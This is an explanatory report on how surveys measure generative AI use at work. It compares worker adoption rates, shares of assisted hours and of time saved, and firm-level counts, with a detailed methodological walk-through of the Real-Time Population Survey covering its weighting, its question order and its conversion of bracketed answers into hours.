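# Measuring Generative AI Use at Work: Shares of Workers, Work Hours, Industries and Occupations

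## What is being measured, and by whom

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that produces text, images, code, audio or video in response to prompts. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, government statisticians, central banks, pollsters, academic economists and the AI companies themselves have tried to measure how much people use generative AI at work. Some count workers, some count hours and some count firms, and published figures for the United States in the same season can differ by a factor of four.

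Surveys also differ in the technology they cover. The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which has the longest public US series on work hours, asks employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). The Census Bureau asks firms about artificial intelligence in general, and its 2023 wording gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. A warehouse that forecasts demand with an old machine-learning model could therefore truthfully answer yes to the Census Bureau even if none of its employees use generative AI for their jobs.

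Even a carefully defined survey question can mismeasure AI use. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, Goldschlag points out that respondents may not understand a technical definition, while a vague one can inflate or deflate the count. Some people use AI without knowing it because a vendor has built it into software they already had. Respondents' understanding of "AI" also shifts as the products change, so the same question can come to mean something different over time.

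### Four quantities

Someone who speaks of AI "adoption" at work may have any of four quantities in mind.

The most common measure is the share of workers who use generative AI, which has a loose and a strict version. The work adoption rate is the share of employed people who say they use generative AI for their job, however often. Last-week use is the share who did so at least once in the previous week.

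The assisted-hours share is the number of hours in which people were actively using generative AI at work, divided by all the hours that users and non-users worked. Bick, Blandin and Deming specify in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that non-users stay in the calculation with zero assisted hours. Including them is a large part of why the share is so much smaller than an adoption rate.

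The time-savings share is a separate measure because time spent using generative AI is not the same as time saved. It is the extra hours users say they would have needed without generative AI, again as a percentage of all hours worked.

The remaining measure is the share of firms that use AI. A firm-weighted average counts a two-person bakery and a national bank equally. An employment-weighted average weights each firm by its number of employees, so it approximates the share of workers whose employer uses AI, whether or not those workers use it themselves.

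The RPS takes the worker and hour measures from the same respondents, so differences between surveys cannot explain the gap between them. For the second quarter of 2026, the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports 39.2% for last-week use, 6.3% for assisted hours and 2.2% for hours saved. (FRED is the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.) Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, the website where the survey's economists publish their results, has a later wave from August, but its headline figures do not include last-week use.

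| RPS measure | Base | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work adoption rate | Employed people | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Last-week use | Employed people | 39.2% | – |
| Assisted-hours share | All work hours | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Time-savings share | All work hours | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The August adoption figure should be compared with the 45.2% for May that Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, took from the same tracker. Comparing it with the 39.2% would wrongly suggest that use had risen slightly. Like for like, the adoption rate fell by almost five points in a quarter, to about its November 2025 level. The series is not seasonally adjusted, but summer is not an obvious explanation, since the rate rose between the second and third quarters of 2025. One wave is weak evidence of a reversal, but it is a good reason not to quote the May figures as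 if adoption were still rising.

### A ten-person office

In a hypothetical office, ten people each work 40 hours a week, for a total of 400 hours. Last week, an analyst actively used a chatbot for 16 hours, a copywriter for 6, the office manager for 2.5, and the accountant for half an hour. A fifth colleague uses it occasionally but didn't last week. The other five never use it.

The work adoption rate in this office is 50% and last-week use is 40%. The four active users spent 25 hours using the software, so the assisted-hours share is 25 out of 400, or 6.25%. If they estimate that the same work would have taken them nine more hours without it, the time-savings share is 2.25%. If the office is a separate firm, it counts as one adopter in a firm-weighted survey. An employment-weighted survey counts all ten people as working for an adopter, including the five who have never used a chatbot.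 The numbers are made up, but all except the firm count are close to the RPS figures for spring 2026.

Economists distinguish a technology's extensive margin, the number of people who use it, from its intensive margin, the amount each user uses it. If two of the abstainers each try the chatbot for half an hour next week, last-week use rises from 40% to 60%, but the assisted-hours share rises only from 6.25% to 6.5%. If instead nobody new joins but the copywriter goes from six hours to twenty, last-week use stays at 40% and the assisted-hours share rises to 9.75%. Far more of the office's work changes in the second case, but a headline about adoption would report a boom only in the first.

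The same split works on the real figures. If users and non-users work equally long weeks, 6.3% of all hours spread over 39.2% of workers is about 16% of a user's hours, or a little over six hours in a forty-hour week. The FRED Blog gives starting values of 28.2% for last-week use in the third quarter of 2024 and 4.1% for assisted hours at roughly the same time, or about 14.5% of a user's hours. Had that 14.5% stayed the same while the share of workers using AI grew to 39.2%, the assisted-hours share would still have reached about 5.7%. So about three quarters of the rise came from more people using the software, and the rest from heavier use.

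The FRED Blog's reading is that existing users are using the tools more. They may well be, but an average over all users cannot show whether they are, because newcomers who start with half an hour a week lower the average while longer-term users raise it.

### Why economists want hours

An adoption rate gives the same weight to a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week and a worker who uses one all day. That is enough for a trainer who wants to know how many staff have ever tried the software. But economists mostly want to know how the technology affects output, and they measure productivity as output per hour worked. They can use the share of work hours spent using AI in that calculation, but to use the share of workers they also need to know how intensively those workers use it.

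*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, breaks down the RPS figures for November 2025: 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their job at all, 35.2% had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily. More than two thirds of those who used it for work were therefore not daily users. Counting days of use helps, but a measure of time is needed to distinguish one question a day from eight hours a day.

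Intensity can also change at a different pace from adoption. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, based on polling by the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. Over nearly the same months, the RPS work adoption rate rose a little and then fell, and the assisted-hours share also fell between May and August. The Epoch AI figure covers all adults and includes use outside work, so both sources could be right if much of the new near-daily use happens at home. A reader who took the Epoch AI figure as a measure of workplace use, however, would infer a sharp rise in 2026 that the RPS does not show.

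### Who does the measuring

Three economists run the RPS: David Deming of Harvard, Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt and Alexander Bick of the St. Louis Fed. In each wave, they survey about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64 online. The survey began in 2020. The team added questions on generative AI in August 2024 and has asked them every quarter since. FRED carries 137 data series from the survey, some broken down by industry and occupation.

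The RPS copies much of its design from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the official monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. According to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), the team uses the CPS questions on demographics and jobs, word for word where practical, so that it can check its answers against a much larger survey. Goldschlag notes that the CPS reaches more than 65,000 households but does not ask about AI. Researchers who use it to study AI therefore have to combine its occupation data with exposure scores, which are predictions of how far AI could affect an occupation, made without observing whether anyone in it uses AI.

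The Census Bureau surveys households through the Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey (HTOPS). It gives workers a list of job tasks and asks about their AI use for each one. The Bureau also surveys firms every two weeks in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The BTOS sample is about 1.2 million businesses, but only around 20,000 answered each round in late 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys senior executives at firms in its Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), which included questions on AI in November 2025.

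Gallup, the polling company, surveys employees aged 18 and over from a standing panel recruited by random sampling. It asks about AI in general and reports how often people use it. In August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page, 16% of US employees used AI daily in their role, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. All three figures come from the same survey, and a journalist could report any of them as the "share of workers using AI".

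AI companies also hold another kind of evidence, the logs of their users' conversations. Researchers have published studies of logs from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, sorting the conversations by type of work. Logs do not depend on anyone's memory, and they contain far more data than a survey can collect. But they contain nothing about people who never use the product, as Bick, Blandin and their co-authors stress, so they cannot by themselves yield a share of workers or of work hours. They also rarely show the user's occupation, because a request to tidy up a paragraph looks much the same whether it comes from a lawyer or a nurse.

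### How far apart the answers lie

Economists noticed early that these surveys disagreed. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve Board note, reviewed the surveys then available. According to Allen, there were 16, and their estimates of work-related use in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%. Estimates varied more among surveys of firms, which ranged from 5% to about 40%, than among surveys of workers, which ranged from 20% to 40%.

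Crane and colleagues attribute part of the spread in estimates to measurement, but they put more weight on the trend, since every survey with data over time showed adoption rising fast. This suggests that a change within one survey is more reliable than a difference between two, as long as the question stays the same. The Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, from whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether they used it in any business function, and the BTOS adoption rate went from 10% to 17%. That jump reflects the new wording rather than a surge in adoption.

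The estimates still differed widely after more data became available. Allen compares three surveys from the last two months of 2025. In the BTOS, 18% of firms used AI, and in the RPS, 41% of workers used generative AI. In the SBU, weighted by employment, 78% of the workforce was at firms that used AI. The SBU figure for large language models alone, the technology behind chatbots, was 54%, much closer to the RPS figure. Allen attributes most of the remaining spread to differences in what each survey counts and whom it samples, and so does not choose one survey as the best overall. The BTOS is the better source for the share of businesses that have adopted AI, and the RPS for the share of workers who use generative AI. Allen treats the SBU figure as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools at work.

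## Estimating the share of workers who use generative AI

The RPS work adoption rate for May 2026, 45.2%, is based on answers from roughly 3,500 employed people. They had signed up with a market-research company to fill in questionnaires for money and were not randomly sampled from the population. The economists who run the survey take several steps to estimate the share for the US workforce from these answers, and their choices can move the figure by several percentage points. The fullest account of those choices is in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Management Science*, 2026), which has a long methodological appendix.

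### Recruiting and screening respondents

Qualtrics, a large commercial survey company, runs the fieldwork. Its panel has about 15 million members, who joined online. In their 2026 study of work tasks, Bick and colleagues write that a respondent gets 30 to 50% of the $5.50 paid for each completed questionnaire, or $1.65 to $2.75.

In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, so statisticians can work out how far the result is likely to be from the truth. They cannot reliably do this for a panel of volunteers, because they do not know how likely any particular person was to join. The RPS team tries to compensate first with quotas and later with weights. For the quotas, it tells Qualtrics to target invitations so that the sample resembles the US population aged 18 to 64 in gender, age, race and ethnicity, education, marital status, number of children, household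 income and region.

Because the volunteers are paid, they also have a reason to rush through the survey. Respondents must first say whether they will give thoughtful and honest answers, and the survey ends for anyone who declines or "can't promise either way". The software also drops people who finish in less than half the median time recorded in a small trial launch. Qualtrics staff then remove suspicious responses. The published appendix says this is typically around 10% of responses, although an earlier version of the paper said 1 to 3%. Finally, the economists read what people typed about their industry and throw out answers that look as if a bot wrote them, which have numbered fewer than ten per wave.

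The quotas make the sample similar to the population, but the match is not exact. In the August and November 2024 waves, 11.7% of respondents were aged 18 to 24, against 15% in the CPS. People with no more than a high-school education made up 32.9% of the sample and 37.1% of the CPS, and the gap was wider among the employed (27.1% against 32.8%). Households with incomes under $50,000 were over-represented. The shortage of less educated workers matters most here, because workers without a college degree use generative AI about half as often as graduates. An average of the raw answers would therefore be too high.

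### The question and its 1984 model

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming 2024, revised February 2025), an earlier working paper version of the same paper, gives the full wording of the questions. Respondents first read a definition of generative AI as artificial intelligence that "creates text, images, audio, or video in response to prompts", with ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples. The definition includes product names because some people know ChatGPT but not the term "generative AI".

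Employed respondents then answer the question used for the headline figure: "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The answer is yes or no, with no minimum amount of use. Those who say yes also report how many days they used it in the last week, for how long, which products they used and for which tasks.

Bick, Blandin and Deming adapted their question from the Current Population Survey (CPS). In October 1984, a CPS supplement asked workers, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" The Census Bureau repeated the question in 1989, 1993, 1997, 2001 and 2003, dropping the word "directly" in the last two rounds. The economists used the shorter version but asked about generative AI instead of computers, so their results can be compared with data on computer use as far back as 1984.

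### Weighting the answers

The team weights each respondent to correct imbalances that remain after the quotas. People from groups that are underrepresented in the sample count for more than one person, and people from overrepresented groups count for less. Weighting is easy for a single characteristic, but with several, adjusting for one tends to unbalance another. Raking therefore adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until the sample matches the population on all of them. The method dates from a 1940 paper by W. Edwards Deming (not the Deming on this team) and Frederick Stephan.

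Suppose that in a sample of 100 workers, 50 have a degree and 50 are under 40. If official figures show that 40% of all workers have a degree and half are under 40, the sample has the right age split but too many workers with degrees.

| Group | Respondents | After matching education | After matching age | Final weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, under 40 | 30 | 24 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| Degree, 40 or over | 20 | 16 | 15.4 | 15.2 |
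| No degree, under 40 | 20 | 24 | 25.0 | 25.2 |
| No degree, 40 or over | 30 | 36 | 34.6 | 34.8 |

Matching education means giving each worker with a degree a weight of 0.8 and each worker without one a weight of 1.2. That produces the right totals of 40 graduates and 60 non-graduates, but only 48 of the weighted 100 are now under age 40, because graduates in this sample are mostly young. Matching age fixes this but raises the graduate total to 40.4. Matching education again returns it to 40 and leaves the age split off by less than a tenth of a point. After a few more rounds the weights stop changing, at 0.83 for a young graduate and 1.16 for an older worker without a degree.

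Suppose the shares using generative AI in the four groups, from the top of the table down, are 60%, 40%, 30% and 20%. The raw sample then has 38 users out of 100, while the weighted estimate is 35.5%.

The RPS rakes on a much larger scale, to 48 characteristics and combinations of characteristics with 295 categories in total. These include the demographic traits used in the quotas, most of them combined with gender and some divided more finely (education has six levels instead of three). They also include employment rates within demographic groups and the shares of workers in the main occupation groups, some of which the team merges because they have too few respondents. All the targets come from the CPS.

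Raking assumes that people in the sample resemble people outside it who belong to the same group, for example that young graduates in the sample resemble other young graduates. If people who join online panels are keener on software than others in their group, the sample will overstate use. In the small example, if the true rates are a tenth lower in every group than in the sample (54%, 36%, 27% and 18%), the true share is 31.9%. Raking will still return 35.5%, however many characteristics the statistician adds, unless one of them captures that keenness.

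### Checking the sample

The weights force the RPS to match the CPS on the characteristics used in raking, so agreement on those characteristics proves little. Occupation shares in the two surveys correlate perfectly after weighting, which Bick and colleagues note is mechanical. Comparisons of unweighted data, or of characteristics not used in the weighting, are more informative.

Before weighting, the correlation between occupation shares in the RPS and the CPS was 0.88 in late 2024, and only the share of managers differed greatly. In the four waves from August 2025 to May 2026, the correlation was 0.85. The weights do not use earnings or industry. The distribution of weekly earnings was similar in the two surveys before weighting and closer afterward. The correlation between industry shares was 0.89 before weighting and 0.91 afterward. It was lower in the June 2024 pilot, at 0.74, because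 people who were unsure of their industry chose "Other Services". The team now asks those people to describe their workplace in their own words and offers them likely industry codes.

One check gives some reason to worry that the RPS panel attracts technically minded people, who probably use generative AI more than others with the same education. Among respondents with a college degree, the correlation between fields of study in the RPS and in the American Community Survey, a very large Census Bureau survey, was 0.83 before weighting and 0.86 after. The most over-represented field in the RPS was computing, mathematics and statistics.

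However, Bick and colleagues cite earlier work in which the RPS produced results close to those of government surveys for hours worked, job tenure and working from home, none of which its quotas targeted. Working from home is the most relevant measure because people who do it are also likely to use chatbots. If the panel had included far too many of them, it should have overestimated how common working from home was.

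To test whether the result depended on Qualtrics, the team added its questions to the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA) in December 2024. The SWAA is a monthly online survey of Americans aged 20 to 64 that uses a different company and panel. Its raw sample was less balanced than that of the RPS, with 58.6% women. The SWAA's own weights implied that only 59% of the population had a job, compared with 75.7% in the CPS, so the team built new weights by its own method.

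Bick and colleagues found that 27.1% of SWAA workers used generative AI for their job, close to the 26.5% in the two RPS waves. Both figures predate a later revision. Use in the previous week was also similar, at 23.8% in the SWAA and 22.9% in the RPS. The surveys differed more on daily use, which was 6.6% in the SWAA and 9.0% in the RPS, so the RPS figure for daily use deserves more caution than its figure for any use.

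This replication makes it unlikely that the headline number is specific to one company's panel. It cannot show that online panels in general are representative, because both surveys rely on people who volunteer to answer questions online. To check that, the economists compared their results with those of the Pew Research Center, which recruits through random postal addresses and includes people without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27% of adults aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT, and the RPS figure for late 2024 was 29%.

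The Pew and RPS estimates match less closely than they seem to, because Pew asked its question at least six months earlier, when fewer people had tried ChatGPT, and the later revision raised the RPS figure for ChatGPT to 32.3%. The five-point difference could reflect half a year of growth, bias in an online panel, or both. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that their samples could still differ from the population in ways they do not observe. The comparisons make a very large error implausible, but they don't rule out an error of a few points.

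### The order of the questions

An experiment in August 2025 led to the revision. Until then, the survey defined generative AI and then asked respondents whether they had heard of it before the survey. Those who said no skipped all the questions that followed, and the team counted them as non-users. This seems harmless, since people can't knowingly use something they have never heard of.

In the August 2025 wave, the economists randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of the questions. They asked one group in the old order, awareness first and then use. They asked the other group first whether they used generative AI, and then asked those who said no for their reasons, one of which was that they had not heard of it. In the awareness-first group, 79.6% had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the use-first group.

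A gap of nearly nine points between two random halves of a sample of about 5,000 is unlikely to be due to chance. Among those who had heard of generative AI, about the same share used it in both groups, so the people the old order missed included users and non-users in the usual proportions. Some respondents who used generative AI had apparently said they had never heard of it, just after reading a definition that mentioned ChatGPT.

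Bick and colleagues suspect that these respondents expected a "no" to spare them follow-up questions. People who have filled in many surveys will have learned that answering "no" to an opening question often lets them skip a page of follow-ups, and that the pay for a completed questionnaire is the same either way. In the use-first version, a "no" leads immediately to another question.

The experiment shows that question order changes the answers, but it does not by itself show which order gives the correct ones, since a direct question about use might also lead some people to say yes carelessly. The economists reasonably treat the higher figures as correct, because skipped questions explain the pattern well and the same gap appeared for use at work, for use at home and across employment status.

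They then corrected the old data. Within groups defined by gender, age, education and employment status, they raised the weights of users in the awareness-first group relative to non-users until that group's rates of use equalled those of the use-first group. They applied the same adjustment to the 2024 waves, in which everyone had answered in the old order. This is valid only if the bias was about as large in 2024 as in 2025. As support, they note that the share of respondents who said they had heard of generative AI was almost the same in August 2024 (79.4%) as a year later (79.6%).

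The correction raised reported use in 2024 by about five to six percentage points, more than the gap in awareness would suggest. If people who have heard of generative AI use it at the same rate in both groups, raising awareness from 79.6% to 88.4% should increase measured use by 11%, which is only three points on an unrevised work rate of 26.5%. Some of the difference may arise because "similar" rates of use need not be identical and the correction works group by group. The starting awareness figure is also less certain than it seems. The working paper reported 74.5% awareness for August and November 2024 together, which is hard to reconcile with 79.4% in August and no trend, unless the two figures use different weights. Starting from 74.5%, the same calculation gives an increase of about five points.

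Many publications still carry the old numbers. In the first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) reported that just over 24% of workers had used generative AI in the week before the August 2024 survey. The revised figure for the same week is 28.2%. A project page by Bick, Blandin and Deming still gives 23% for last-week use and 9% for use every workday in late 2024, and its long list of press and policy coverage includes the *New York Times* and the Congressional Budget Office. ALFRED, the St. Louis Fed's archive of superseded data, does not help to trace the change, because its earliest versions of the series in the *Real-Time Population Survey* category date from June 2026, after the revision.

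Comparing an unrevised figure with a newer one overstates the growth in adoption. Adoption appears to rise by almost 19 points between the unrevised 26.5% in late 2024 and 45.2% in May 2026. On revised figures, the rise is 12 to 14 points, depending on whether the comparison starts in August or November.

### The series since August 2024

The revised series below comes from Bick and colleagues, through FRED, with the latest wave from Harvard University's tracker.

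| Quarter | Work adoption rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 33.3% | – |
| Q4 2024 | 31.0% | −2.3 |
| Q1 2025 | 32.7% | +1.7 |
| Q2 2025 | 35.1% | +2.3 |
| Q3 2025 | 37.4% | +2.3 |
| Q4 2025 | 40.7% | +3.4 |
| Q1 2026 | 43.4% | +2.7 |
| Q2 2026 | 45.2% | +1.8 |
| Q3 2026 | 40.5% | −4.7 |

Even with a random sample of 3,500 workers, the estimated share would be off by up to about 1.7 points in most waves, and the change between two waves by up to about 2.3. Weighting widens these margins somewhat. Most of the quarterly changes in the table are therefore barely distinguishable from noise individually, and the small dip at the end of 2024 may have been noise. But noise is unlikely to explain six rises in a row that total 14 points.

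By the same test, the 4.7-point fall in August 2026 is about twice what sampling error alone would normally produce. It probably reflects a change in how people work, or in who answered the survey or how they answered, and the next wave should help to tell which. From August 2024 to August 2026, the work adoption rate rose by seven points. Use for any purpose rose by 16 points among all adults aged 18 to 64, from 44.6% to 60.8%.

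The question sets no minimum amount of use, but answers to the follow-up questions indicate that people who tried a chatbot only once make up little of the adoption rate. Based on The FRED Blog's figures for last-week use (28.2% in August 2024 and 39.2% in spring 2026), about six in seven people who say they use generative AI at work have used it in the last seven days.

Daily use has grown less than overall adoption. The share of workers who used generative AI every workday was 12.1% in August 2024, 9.1% in November 2024 and, in Allen's breakdown, 12% in November 2025. Over the year to November 2025, the adoption rate rose by almost ten percentage points and daily use by about three, which returned daily use to about its August 2024 level. Either most of the workers who started using generative AI after August 2024 were occasional users, or they replaced daily users who had cut back.

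### Use that workers do not notice

Goldschlag's point about AI that vendors build into existing software also applies to the RPS. A worker may not think of a meeting tool that writes up the minutes as generative AI. The survey's definition does little to correct this, because its examples are products that people open on purpose and it refers to prompts, which many built-in features do not need.

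The questionnaire asks about built-in tools only after respondents have said that they use generative AI. They then see a list of products, with an entry for features embedded in other software, such as Microsoft Copilot. In late 2024, on the revised figures, 15.8% of all respondents ticked that entry, which put it third after ChatGPT (32.3%) and Gemini (19.0%). Someone whose only contact with generative AI was the meeting tool would probably have said no to the earlier question, and so would not have seen the list that might have reminded them.

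Nearly all errors of this sort lower the estimate. A few workers may count an old spellchecker as generative AI, but many more are likely to overlook generative AI that runs in the background. Considering this error alone, the RPS figure is a lower bound on the share of workers whose work involves generative AI, whether or not they know it. However, a panel that overrepresents keen users would raise the estimate, and nobody has measured either error well enough to say which is larger. The undercount probably also grows as vendors add more features that need no prompt, so a flat adoption rate would not necessarily mean that the technology had stopped spreading.

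### Generative AI and the early computer

The 1984 wording allows a direct comparison with computer use. In October 1984, 25% of workers used a computer for their job, three years after the release of the IBM PC, which Bick and colleagues treat as the first mass-market computer. In their unrevised data, 26.5% of workers used generative AI for their job in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, so they concluded that the two technologies had spread through workplaces about equally fast. The revised data show that generative AI spread faster, with 33.3% of workers using it for their job in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch.

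Generative AI's lead over personal computers had grown by 2026. According to Harvard University's tracker, generative AI reached a work adoption rate of about 44% in a third of the time that personal computers took. ChatGPT was then about three and a half years old, which implies that computers took roughly ten years. The tracker dates this claim to August 2026, but 44% is closer to the results of the two previous survey waves than to August's 40.5%.

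How fast computers appear to have spread depends on the starting date. Computers took seven years to reach a quarter of workers if one counts from 1977, when the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 went on sale. The economists counted from 1981 because the IBM PC, released that year, was the first computer to sell more than a million units. They disclose that they based their starting dates partly on ChatGPT's answers.

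The two surveys' questions are more alike than their samples. The computer figures come from a large official household survey and the generative AI figures from an online panel of paid volunteers, so if the panel leans towards people who use technology, the comparison overstates generative AI adoption. Computers were also expensive in 1984, while many generative AI products are free and run on equipment that workers already have. Equal adoption rates would not imply equal benefits, since people will try a free tool for a much smaller gain. Cost may also explain why the gap is so much wider outside work, where 34% of adults used generative AI in late 2024, even before the revision, while about 5% had used a computer at home in 1984.

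Early users of generative AI resembled early users of computers in most respects. In the unrevised data, which reportedly show the same patterns as the revised data, 18% of workers without a college degree used generative AI in 2024, compared with 36% of those with a bachelor's degree and 41% of those with a graduate degree. For computers in 1984, the figures were 20%, 43% and 42%. Workers over 50 had lower rates of use both times. Only the difference between men and women reversed. In 2024, 29% of men and 24% of women used generative AI, whereas in 1984, 30% of women and 22% of men used computers, because offices had given many of the first machines to secretaries.

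## Turning days and minutes of use into a share of work hours

The RPS estimates hours from two of its follow-up questions: on how many workdays people used generative AI for their job in the previous week, and how long they used it on those days. Respondents choose from brackets, which Bick and colleagues list in the notes to their FRED data. The options for days are one, more than one, or every workday. The four brackets for time have boundaries at 15 minutes, one hour and four hours a day.

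Few people could recall exactly how many minutes they used a chatbot on a given day, but most can say whether it was under or over an hour. However, these answers only place each person's weekly total within a range, which is often wide.

### From brackets to hours

The low end of a worker's range is the fewest days consistent with their answers multiplied by the shortest time per day, and the high end is the most days multiplied by the longest time. An answer of "more than one" workday means at least two days and at most one fewer than the worker's total workdays, since otherwise the worker would have answered "every workday".

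In the February 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick and colleagues give the example of someone who worked 40 hours over five days and used generative AI on several of them, for 15 minutes to an hour each time. The minimum is two days of 15 minutes, or half an hour, which is 1.25% of the hours worked. The maximum is four days of one hour, or 10%. The midpoint is 2.25 hours, or 5.6%.

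The table below applies the same rules to every combination of answers for a worker with that schedule. The bottom row needs an extra assumption because "more than 4 hours" has no upper limit, so the table uses the whole eight-hour working day there.

| Time per day of use | One day | Several days | Every workday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 0–0.25 hours | 0–1 hours | 0–1.25 hours |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 0.25–1 hours | 0.5–4 hours | 1.25–5 hours |
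| 1 to 4 hours | 1–4 hours | 2–16 hours | 5–20 hours |
| More than 4 hours | 4–8 hours | 8–32 hours | 20–40 hours |

For the national figure, let *a* be a worker's assisted hours last week, *h* the hours that person actually worked, and *w* the survey weight. Then:

Assisted-hours share = 100 × (sum of *w* × *a*) ÷ (sum of *w* × *h*)

Both sums cover everyone who worked that week, including non-users, whose *a* is zero. They exclude people who had a job but were away all week. Setting every worker's *a* to the bottom of their range gives a lower bound for the country, and setting it to the top gives an upper bound. The published series is the midpoint of the two.

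The formula divides total assisted hours by total hours worked instead of averaging each worker's percentage. If one person works 20 hours, 10 of them with a chatbot, and another works 60 hours without one, the average of their percentages is 25%, but only 10 of their 80 hours, or 12.5%, were assisted. An economist who wants to know how much of a country's labor involves generative AI needs the share of total hours.

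The gap between the two bounds comes from the answer brackets, so a larger sample would not narrow it the way it would narrow a margin of error.

Taking the midpoint is a convention, and it probably overestimates hours of use. In the economists' example, the middle number of days is three and the middle time is 37.5 minutes, which multiply to just under 1.9 hours rather than 2.25. People may also cluster toward the bottom of a bracket. For example, more of them may use a chatbot for 90 minutes a day than for three and a half hours.

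### How much depends on the heaviest users

In the ten-person office described earlier, the four active users spent 25 hours with the software, or 6.25% of the office's 400 work hours. Suppose the analyst's 16 hours were spread evenly over five days, the copywriter's six over three days and the office manager's two and a half over five, while the accountant's half hour fell on a single day. The RPS method would turn their answers into a range of 8.5 to 42 hours. The midpoint is 25.25 hours, or 6.3%, very close to the actual share. That is partly luck, because the method puts the analyst 3.5 hours too low and the copywriter three hours too high, and these errors nearly cancel.

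Now suppose the analyst's use rises from 3 hours 12 minutes a day to 4 hours 15 minutes. The office's true total rises by a little over five hours, to 7.6% of weekly work hours. But the analyst's answer changes from "1 to 4 hours" to "more than 4 hours", so the analyst's midpoint rises from 12.5 hours a week to 30, and the estimate for the office rises to 10.7%.

In the appendix to the published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick and colleagues show how users' answers to the two questions combined in November 2024. Of all workers, 9.1% had used generative AI every workday, 9.6% on several days and 7.7% on one day. Of the daily users, 22.9% chose "more than 4 hours". Applying the ranges in the table to these answers, and assuming that everyone worked five eight-hour days, gives a national share of work hours between 1.9% and 6.4%, with a midpoint of 4.2%. The official midpoint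 for late 2024 is 4.1%, so the simplification makes little difference. The close match also suggests that the economists cap the "more than 4 hours" bracket at close to a full working day.

The reconstruction makes it possible to see where the assisted hours come from.

| Use in the previous week, November 2024 | Share of workers | Share of assisted hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every workday, more than 4 hours a day | 2.1% | 37% |
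| Every workday, 1 to 4 hours a day | 3.9% | 29% |
| Every workday, under 1 hour a day | 3.1% | 5% |
| Several days | 9.6% | 24% |
| One day | 7.7% | 4% |
| None | 73.6% | 0% |

About one worker in fifty accounts for more than a third of all assisted hours. The survey doesn't show whether these workers used generative AI for four hours a day or all day. If each used it for exactly four hours a day, the national midpoint would fall from 4.2% to about 3.7%. If they used it all day, the midpoint would rise to 4.7%.

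In February 2025, the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* reported that generative AI assisted between 6.0% and 24.9% of users' work hours, and concluded that it was an integral part of their routines. In the reconstruction, people who had used generative AI that week averaged more than six hours with it, but the median was a little over two, so the conclusion is fair for the average but not for the typical user.

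This concentration makes the series noisier than the adoption rate. With a random sample of about 3,700 workers, the November 2024 midpoint would have a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points either way. At 2026 levels, a change between two waves would have to exceed roughly 0.7 points to be distinguishable from chance, and weighting raises that threshold. The fall from 6.3% in May 2026 to 5.3% in August exceeds the threshold, though not by much.

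Estimates for small groups are far less reliable. In production occupations, which are mostly factory jobs, the FRED data from Bick and colleagues show the assisted-hours share rising from 3.2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 5.7% in the third, then falling to 3.7% in the fourth. AI use in factory work is unlikely to have risen and fallen that much in two quarters. In a group of 200 respondents, one person who reports using AI for more than four hours every workday adds nearly 0.4 percentage points, so six or seven such people would be enough to produce the jump.

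Heavy users also tend to be well paid. When Bick and colleagues weight each hour by the worker's wage, the share for November 2024 is 7.0% rather than 4.1%. The average assisted hour therefore paid about 70% more than the average hour of work. The 7.0% figure is more relevant to questions about the value of work that involves generative AI, and the 4.1% figure to questions about people's time.

### From 0.5% to 6.3%

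Several versions of this statistic exist, and only about half of the steep increase across them reflects a change in how people work. In the table, the midpoints for the first two rows are calculated from the published ranges.

| Publication | Survey wave | Last-week use | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, September 2024 | August 2024 | 24.2% | 0.5–3.5% | 2.0% |
| Revision, February 2025 | November 2024 | 21.7% | 1.3–5.4% | 3.35% |
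| Published version and FRED, 2026 | November 2024, reweighted | 26.4% | 1–7% | 4.1% |
| FRED, 2026 | May 2026 | 39.2% | – | 6.3% |
| Harvard University's tracker | August 2026 | – | – | 5.3% |

The August 2024 questionnaire had coarser brackets. Users could choose only between every workday and some workdays, and the top answer for time was "more than an hour". In the first version of the paper, Bick and colleagues therefore had to allow for "some" meaning a single day. The lower bound for the worker in their example would have been 15 minutes for the week instead of half an hour.

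The coarse top bracket mattered more. Someone who used a chatbot all day, every workday, counted for only five hours a week in the lower bound, because the survey's top answer was more than an hour a day. After the survey added an answer for more than four hours, the same person counted for 20. That change alone can account for most of the rise in the lower bound from 0.5% to 1.3%.

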